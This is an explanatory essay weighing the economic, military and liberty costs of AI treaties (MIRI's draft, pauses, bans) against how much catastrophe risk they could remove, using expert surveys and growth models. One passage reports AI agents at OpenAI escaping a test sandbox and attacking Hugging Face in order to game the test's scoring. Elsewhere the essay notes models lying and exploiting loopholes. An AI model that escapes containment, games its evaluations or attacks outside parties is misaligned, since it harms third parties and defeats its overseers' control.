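# The economic and military costs of restricting AI, weighed against the benefits of an AI treaty

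## What would an AI treaty restrict, and what kinds of cost would follow?

An AI treaty is an agreement among states to limit how capable AI systems become or how quickly they improve. Most of the leading developers work in the United States and China, and both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Advocates want a treaty because they fear a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Critics answer that more advanced AI would save lives, increase growth and improve security, and that a limit would forfeit these benefits. Weighing these claims requires knowing what a treaty would forbid, since proposals range from forbidding almost nothing to closing a field of research for decades.

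Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and inference is running the finished model. Compute is the processing power used for either. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Most treaty proposals restrict training much more tightly than inference, which has a large effect on the proposals' cost.

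### The agreement MIRI drafted

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out a treaty text in fifteen articles. The draft limits compute as a proxy for what a system can do, because inspectors can count compute before training but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities that early.

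States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive further training, up to 10^23 FLOP.

These limits would hold new models well below today's frontier in training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A new model would therefore have to use less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The ceiling is this low partly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The proposal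 uses an estimate that this compute falls threefold each year. If research continued at that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today.

The draft treaty restricts training and also research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the technical body could exempt some projects, such as self-driving cars, from the training ceiling.

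Enforcement starts with hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip commonly used as a yardstick) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which 100,000 H100s could do in under three hours. A hobbyist or small laboratory could therefore stay outside the system but could not break the ban in any practical time. Owners of larger clusters would keep their property and could still use it for permitted work, remotely if necessary.

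Permitted work includes running existing AI, such as today's versions of ChatGPT. This greatly reduces the treaty's economic cost, but the permission is conditional. Operators would have to switch chips off whenever inspectors could not verify how they were being used. Scher and colleagues also wrote when existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the work of building superintelligence, and they say that once models can substantially automate AI development, controls must extend to running models (inference). Proposed legislation now addresses the use of models to automate AI development. In November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A treaty signed now might have to restrict some uses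 of existing models that the 2025 text allowed.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each holds a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, had the same training thresholds but gave control to a UN-style agency with a fifteen-member council. Under the later version, states would answer violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military strikes on the offending hardware. The agreement has no end date and is expected to last as long as the safety problems do, potentially decades. A state that withdrew would first have to give up its large chip clusters.

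Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, make some forms of authoritarian abuse possible, give up the American technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They give no figures for these drawbacks. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse, so their case depends on how large that danger is.

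They go further on authoritarianism, claiming that the treaty lowers the risk because without it one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument, since a small group could rule through a superintelligence only if it had solved the control problem, which they expect developers to fail to do. Weaker AI could also concentrate power, for instance through surveillance and propaganda, so their claim partly holds, but it is much weaker than they suggest.

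### From disclosure rules to a permanent ban

MIRI's agreement is near the strict end of the range of possible treaties. The least strict would require only disclosure, without limiting what anyone could build. Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to their own treaty that begins with disclosure rules. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres behind them, and would notify each other before major training runs. Apart from the risk that a rival might learn secrets, the costs are administrative.

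Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it. Amodei's November proposals would do this through mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and waiting periods. OpenAI has proposed a related industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, to be raised as safeguards improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. States could write either proposal into a treaty.

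A pause stops frontier development for a set time. The best-known call for one, an open letter from March 2023, asked for at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that states could still keep the economic benefits of running approved models.

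A halt has no set length and ends only when stated conditions are met. MIRI's draft is one example. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes another, with a cap at the same 10^24 FLOP threshold and regulation starting at 10^21. Despite the shared threshold, the two treaties would cost very different amounts. Miotti's text obliges states to prohibit possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them. On a plain reading, that outlaws GPT-4 and every larger model since, many of which businesses now depend on, while MIRI's draft lets people go on using them.

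The most far-reaching restriction is a permanent ban. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban would not have to restrict today's systems. Its cost would depend on how far below superintelligence regulators drew the line. MIRI's researchers do not know where the danger begins, and they draw the line far below superintelligence.

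### Five kinds of cost

Forgone gains are benefits that a restriction delays or prevents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects such benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. Most of the people who would lose them have no connection with the AI industry. Someone with a disease that better AI would have helped to cure in five years loses far more than a software company does.

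To compare such a loss with a loss of income, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure used in US policy. Economists also discount costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they occur. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit of $100 counts for about $74 if it comes in ten years and about $5 if it comes in a hundred.

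Financial disruption would affect shareholders, lenders and employees of AI and chip companies and, through pension funds, many people who don't think of themselves as AI investors. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost if governments bought chips or compensated their owners. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that states banned under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it sets the size of a market against a valuation of one company's future profits, but no treaty has eliminated an industry this large.

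Adding the fall in share prices to the other costs would count much of the same loss twice. A share price is an estimate of future profits, so it falls when a treaty cancels those profits. Only the further damage is an additional cost: bankruptcies, half-built data centres with no other use, and the years some workers take to find comparable jobs.

Lost military strength is a cost to the citizens of the restricted country and to allies who rely on its protection. A limit that applies equally to every country still takes the most from the one in the lead, which is why MIRI lists the American lead among the things its treaty would give up and lists no equivalent loss for China.

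Monitoring and enforcement would cost money. Under the MIRI draft, the council's members fund the regular budget, so American and Chinese taxpayers would initially pay for it. The earlier version divided the budget among all parties on a scale based on UN dues. Data-centre operators would have to host inspectors, and might have to run their chips more slowly or with restricted connections so that inspectors could tell inference from training. Monitoring and enforcement would also create risks that fall more widely. Inspectors might steal military or commercial secrets, and a strike on a data centre might start a war that killed people in countries with no part in the dispute.

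AI researchers would lose the most liberty. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and their draft provides for interviews with them, checks on where they work, auditors inside some organisations, and penalties for forbidden research. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend this restriction as necessary. The risk to the wider public is less definite, but a government that tracks chips and supervises training gains powers it could misuse. These harms have no market price, so a total in dollars will omit them unless someone accounts for them separately.

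### Gains delayed and gains lost

If a treaty delays a stream of benefits by ten years without otherwise changing it, the stream loses about a quarter of its present value at a 3 percent discount rate. A permanent ban on the same technology eliminates all of that value, as does a catastrophe that leaves nobody to enjoy the benefits. Much of the disagreement about cost comes from confusing delay with permanent loss. A higher discount rate increases the loss from delay, but it also shrinks the present value of the long human future that a treaty is supposed to protect.

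Some losses from a temporary treaty are permanent. A patient who dies in the fifth year of a ten-year pause gains nothing from a cure found after it ends. If a halt has open-ended conditions, it is harder to tell which losses are permanent, because the forgone benefits are delayed if the conditions are eventually met and lost if they never are. Scher and colleagues allow that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially, though they doubt that it would be enough. If a pause of that length would reduce risk substantially, the later decades of a halt would sacrifice more benefits and reduce risk less than the early years, so the two periods can be judged separately.

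### Restriction alone and restriction together

Who else is bound by a restriction matters as much as how long it lasts. A unilateral restriction binds only the country that accepts it, while a mutual restriction also binds its rivals. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but the agreement wasn't enforced elsewhere, a third party might catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate is based on a comparison of the two countries' models in 2025 and could easily have changed since. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and A News reports that it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

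The largest costs depend on whether a limit is unilateral or mutual. If one country limits AI alone, other countries still build much of the new technology, so the world gives up little of the benefit and avoids little of the danger. The country that stopped loses military ground and industry to those that did not. Under a mutual limit, the relative military loss shrinks to whatever lead the front-runner held. However, the whole world gives up the gains from the restricted technology, and inspection, which a country acting alone hardly needs, becomes one of the main expenses.

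Amodei's objection to a halt shows why the two need separate accounts. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first is a strong reason for the United States not to stop alone. It applies to a halt that also binds China only if China could cheat without being caught. If it could not, his case would have to rest mainly on the benefits and on his confidence that AI can be built safely.

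## How much risk could a treaty remove?

The main benefit of an AI treaty would be a lower probability of catastrophe. How much lower depends on the probability of catastrophe without a treaty, the share of that probability that extra time would remove, and the chance that the treaty holds long enough to provide the time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance without a treaty, that extra time would remove half of this, and that the treaty has a 60 percent chance of holding. Multiplying the three gives the reduction:

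10% × 50% × 60% = 3 percentage points

In the original example, the treaty lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 7 percent. Changing any one input can make the benefit very small. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, the same treaty reduces it by only 0.03 percentage points. If someone puts it at 50 percent but expects extra time to remove only a hundredth of the danger, the reduction is 0.3 points, so they have a weaker reason to sign than the person in the original example, despite being more pessimistic.

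### The probability of catastrophe without a treaty

The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

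The central question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The illustrative treaty would remove 3 percentage points of risk based on the median, or about 5.5 based on the mean.

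This survey question covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive without control over their own affairs. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in the MIRI draft to support their statement that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of extinction, but some of that 10 percent belongs to futures in which people survive. The question also doesn't tell respondents to assume that governments will do nothing. Some of them presumably expected regulation and gave lower answers because of it, in which case the probability without a treaty is somewhat higher than the survey figure.

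Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea they are supposed to measure, because asking about extinction already implies that AI poses an existential threat. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigns different versions of the question at random, and that in 2023 all three had medians of 5 or 10 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The random assignment shows that small changes of wording matter little, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because every version still mentions extinction.

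In a different survey, from summer 2024, only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, Portfolio reports. In the same survey, 54 percent said that AI has more benefits than risks and 9 percent said the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025). Both results are compatible with the 10 percent median, since a person can worry mostly about misinformation and still think a much worse outcome possible. But they suggest that many respondents had never thought hard about the probability before AI Impacts asked for it.

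The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Between May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused disaster in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

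The match with AI Impacts' 10 percent is largely a coincidence, because the two questions describe different events. AI Impacts asked about human extinction or disempowerment, which would include an AI takeover that killed nobody. The forecasters' question excludes such a takeover but includes an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, which would leave humanity neither extinct nor disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and also arrived at 10 percent. The paper warns that the models' answers probably echo training data that includes the expert surveys, so they add no independent evidence.

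People inside the leading companies tend to give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research has interviewed 22 current and former employees of frontier developers and has published twelve of the interviews so far. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. These people know the newest systems well, and AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers like them because frontier companies now publish less. However, Palisade found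 its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that safety teams are overrepresented. People who choose a career in preventing AI catastrophe probably already thought it was likely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that existential-risk probabilities like these are too unreliable to inform policy. They regard AI as a "normal technology". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four claims in dispute: that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Anyone who accepts all four will put the probability of catastrophe close to zero. On this view, a treaty could also do harm.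 The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as holding that drastic measures against superintelligence make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

They are right that nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and answers of 5 or 10 percent look like round numbers chosen to express unease. But the same lack of evidence means nobody can be confident that the risk is zero. The slow spread of AI also offers less protection than it appears to, because a company trains and tests a model before any customer adopts it, and a loss of control could begin then, inside the developer's own data centre.

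In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could game it.

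The intrusion shows that a leading developer's containment can fail and that hundreds of agents can cooperate in an attack on a company outside the test. This weakens the claim that control alone is enough, at least for control as OpenAI practised it that summer. It does not show that AI systems want lasting power or that people could not have stopped them. The agents had a narrow aim and were taking a hacking test. The incident should therefore raise estimates of how often AI agents will escape their limits more than estimates of an irreversible loss of control.

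The news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers in early October, and 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and "plausible" could mean a 2 percent chance to one respondent and a 40 percent chance to another.

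### How much of the danger extra time would remove

Many researchers who take the danger seriously doubt that slowing AI development would help. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one.

One reason for doubt is that slower progress can increase some dangers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the final stretch of development, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and divides the danger into two parts. State hazard grows with the time spent at a level of capability, because every month brings new opportunities for people to misuse a model and for the model to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from each advance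 to a higher level, because training a stronger model is dangerous however fast developers get there.

Suppose that getting from today's AI to superintelligence takes three years, with a state hazard of 1 percent a year and step hazards that add up to 7 percent. The total risk is about 10 percent. If a treaty extends this to six years and nothing else changes, the state hazard doubles from 3 to 6 percent, the step hazard stays at 7, and the total rises to 13 percent. If safety researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards, the total falls to 6.5 percent. The same delay could therefore add 3 percentage points of risk or remove 3.5, depending on how the time is used.

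A halt, by contrast, stops the steps completely while it lasts, so the world bears only the state hazard of today's capabilities. But all the steps are still ahead when the halt ends, and if nobody has made them safer, the halt has only postponed the danger. Postponement has some value to people who would otherwise have died sooner, but it does little for the long human future that supporters of a treaty want to protect.

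The Forecasting Research Institute offers some evidence that speed matters. The median expert on its panel puts the chance of an AI-caused disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10 percent under rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The difference, four fifths of the risk, is better read as an optimistic limit on what a treaty could achieve, because the forecasters were comparing a world in which AI happens to advance slowly with one in which it happens to advance quickly. AI might be advancing slowly in the first world because it is hard to improve, and that difficulty would persist for decades, whereas a treaty can expire while the technology it held back can still be built.

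Technical safety research is the most important use of the extra time. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether researchers can do this work without frontier models. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers must do much of it before more powerful systems exist. Developers still can't explain with certainty why a model makes a particular choice. They have not stopped models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks, or giving forbidden answers to people who phrase a request cleverly. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure.

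If the hardest problems appear only in stronger models, that also supports continued but slower development, because researchers who work with weaker models may spend a decade solving the wrong problems. Supporters of this approach want to study the most capable models they can still control and use them as research assistants. The Hugging Face intrusion helps their case, since nobody could have observed 700 agents organising an attack by studying the chatbots of 2023. A research ban could also stop useful safety work by accident. As Gan notes, regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and legitimate safety work can make models more capable.

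Those who favour a halt reply that an AI system able to do the hard parts of safety research may already be too dangerous to trust with that work. They also point out that under MIRI's draft, the models that exist when the treaty takes effect would remain available, so researchers could go on examining them throughout the halt.

A longer halt can compensate for slower safety research, up to a point. If safety research without new frontier models moved at a fifth of its present speed, a ten-year halt would produce two years' worth of progress at today's rate, which is a large addition if the alternative is superintelligence in three years. At a twentieth of the speed, it would produce only six months' worth, and a developer might achieve as much by moving staff and compute into safety research now. In one of Gan's scenarios, shifting compute from customers to safety research lowers the probability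 of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent without delaying any capability. The failures that Scher and colleagues list are all visible in existing models, so researchers have several years of work available without building stronger ones. This supports the first years of a delay more strongly than the later ones, when researchers may have learned most of what they can from the old models.

The three-factor calculation can overstate the treaty's benefit because the difficulty of making AI safe affects two of its inputs. The harder the problem is, the more likely catastrophe becomes and the smaller the share of that risk a few extra years would remove. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent and extra time removes a fifth of it, or 3.6 percentage points. If it is easy, the probability is 2 percent and extra time removes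 four fifths, or 1.6 points. On average, extra time removes 2.6 points. The average probability of catastrophe is still 10 percent and the average share removed is still half, so multiplying the averages gives 5 points, nearly twice the true figure. With a 60 percent chance that the treaty holds, its benefit is about 1.6 percentage points rather than 3.

Extra time is most valuable if making AI safe is moderately hard, and developers would fail with three years but succeed with ten. The argument for a treaty depends on this case being reasonably likely. MIRI's researchers think the problem is very hard, so they ask for a halt that could last decades.

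### The chance that the treaty holds

A treaty could fail if a signatory cheats, a leading power withdraws, or a country outside the agreement catches up. It could also fail even if every state complied, because better algorithms might make it possible to train a dangerous system with less compute than the legal limit.

A longer treaty is more likely to collapse before its term ends. A treaty with a 5 percent risk of collapse each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and about a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. The annual risk may not stay constant, because governments change, alliances shift and chips become cheaper. A longer treaty therefore offers more time for safety research but is less likely to deliver all of it. The 60 percent in the original example leaves out the benefit of treaties that end early, even though one that collapses after eight years has still provided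 eight years for research.

Some treaty failures, however, would leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed. The best-known concern is a stockpile of chips. During a pause, factories might keep making chips for permitted uses while developers trained no large models. In Gan's scenario, the compute available to a developer doubles every six months. If that rate continued through a three-year pause, developers would have 64 times as much compute at the end as at the beginning. They could then advance through several levels of capability quickly, leaving safety researchers little time to study one model before the next arrived. Limits on chip production, like those in the proposed "hardwired pause", would reduce the jump in compute.

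If the treaty collapsed, the AI race could also be closer than before. A country or company with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing, but if rivals catch up during the treaty, nobody will have that lead when it ends. States that distrust the agreement might move their most advanced projects into secret military programmes, where outside researchers could not examine them. Enforcing the treaty with military strikes adds the risk of war.

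The calculation can include these effects by subtracting the harm that a failed treaty would do. Suppose that failure leaves the danger a fifth higher than it would have been with no treaty at all. The original example becomes:

10% × (60% × 50% − 40% × 20%) = 2.2 percentage points

With a 60 percent chance of holding, the treaty increases the overall danger only if its failure would raise the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to above 17.5 percent, which would take a very damaging collapse. If the treaty has only a 20 percent chance of holding, a rise from 10 to 11.25 percent is enough to cancel the benefit. An agreement that is likely to fail can therefore be worse than none, even if its failure does only modest harm.

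### Other dangers a treaty might reduce

People who consider a loss of control unlikely may still want a treaty because of other dangers. Scher and colleagues list misuse by criminals and terrorists, war, sudden mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power, and they think humanity could probably survive all of these. These dangers are much more likely than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

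A treaty should get credit only for harm that cheaper measures would not have prevented. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a disaster, which MIT Sloan describes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. On the current path, they put 18 risks above 10 percent. With reasonable and cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. Some of the other 13 may have fallen only from 11 percent to 9, so ordinary regulation would not necessarily make them safe. But the results do show where a treaty might prevent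 harm that those precautions would not.

How much a treaty would reduce misuse depends on whether the harmful act requires a stronger model than those already available. New frontier models might help attackers design viruses or break into well-defended networks, and a treaty could prevent this. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so they would more than double even with slow progress. A treaty would do even less about false information, one of the dangers that worry researchers most often. According to Portfolio, 83 percent of researchers in AI Impacts' survey were seriously concerned about AI spreading it, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Current models can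 produce convincing fakes, and most treaty proposals would let people keep using those models.

Slower AI progress would give displaced workers more time to find new jobs and governments more time to change taxes and benefits. Companies could still automate work with existing models, so a treaty would ease the disruption more than prevent it.

A treaty's effect on political power is harder to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Limits on frontier AI would keep some new tools of surveillance and repression from aspiring autocrats, but they would also give governments control of the world's most valuable computing equipment. A treaty might reduce the risk of authoritarian rule if it had strong courts and independent inspectors, but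 it might increase that risk if it left its powers with a few officials.

War is the most serious of these dangers apart from a loss of control. A country that expected its rival's AI to disable its nuclear forces might attack before the rival finished building it. A limit that both sides accepted and could verify would remove this reason to strike first. Without verification, each side might suspect the other of building such an AI in secret, and the same fear would return.

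## How much economic growth would be given up?

American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which describes work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. If AI follows the same pattern, a treaty would reduce growth modestly. If AI comes to do nearly all work, including invention, a treaty could prevent growth faster than any country has ever sustained.

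AI raises output directly when it does a task more cheaply than a person, who can then do something else. This mostly produces a one-time gain, after which the economy grows at its old pace. AI that does research could raise the growth rate itself. The number of people looking for new ideas has always limited how many are found, and a company could add AI researchers much faster than a university can train human ones. But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so more researchers do not guarantee faster growth.

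### Why the forecasts differ so widely

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, and estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), he expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output, which implies savings of about 13 percent on that work. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Much of the remaining work, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

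This method is reasonable for small savings on a known list of tasks, but the result depends heavily on the list's length. If AI cut costs by 30 percent across a fifth of the economy, the same multiplication would give 6 percent over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. That is the top of the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points, as listed in Cunningham (2025). Goldman Sachs expects businesses to invest and reorganise around AI as they did around electricity, and projects 1.5 points a year. Acemoglu's calculation also excludes AI that does research on its own.

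Jones takes very capable AI seriously and still expects modest growth for a decade or two. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links" will hold the economy back, meaning the tasks that machines still can't do. Growth models describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks need each other. If AI makes a share s of the economy's tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

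(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software makes the country only 2 percent richer. If half of all tasks become free, output doubles with σ at 0.5 but rises only 19 percent with σ at 0.2. Jones also gets 19 percent in an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour. If 98 percent of tasks become free, output rises fiftyfold with σ at 0.5 and less than threefold with σ at 0.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and its size depends on σ, which economists have to estimate from a period when machines did little cognitive work.

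Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data since 1950. Their simulations eventually produce explosive growth, but weak links delay it by about 75 years, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that output in the simulations is only about 4 percent higher by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner.

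Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do everything a human can. In their model, the maximum difficulty of the tasks machines can do rises exponentially, and economic growth depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If harder tasks always remain for people, output grows by about 2 percent a year. If there is a limit, machines reach it after 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and after five in the aggressive one. In the baseline scenario, growth then settles at 18 percent a year.

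The 18 percent follows from a few assumed numbers. Once machines can do all the work, the economy no longer has to wait for more workers, and it grows as fast as it can build more machines. In the model, a unit of capital produces 0.50 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.10 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2 because people prefer steady consumption, gives the growth rate:

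(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18 percent

If a unit of capital produced 0.34 instead, growth would be 10 percent. If production also needed land, minerals or anything else in fixed supply, growth would eventually stop unless other technology kept improving. The scenarios show what full automation might do, but they offer little evidence about when it will happen. Measured per year, Korinek's number is more than 200 times Acemoglu's. AI Frontiers describes the gap as 25-fold because it compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total.

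Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also models the investment that pays for automation. In its model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in more compute. *GATE* (2025) reports growth of roughly 6 to 60 percent a year during automation, which is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent. The key assumption is that enough compute can eventually automate any task, including physical work, without robots. Under the default settings, AI investment immediately rises to 20 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The technical paper on *GATE* (2025) notes that users can cap the size of training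 runs to imitate regulation, so the model could be used to estimate a treaty's cost directly, although the estimate would depend on the same assumptions.

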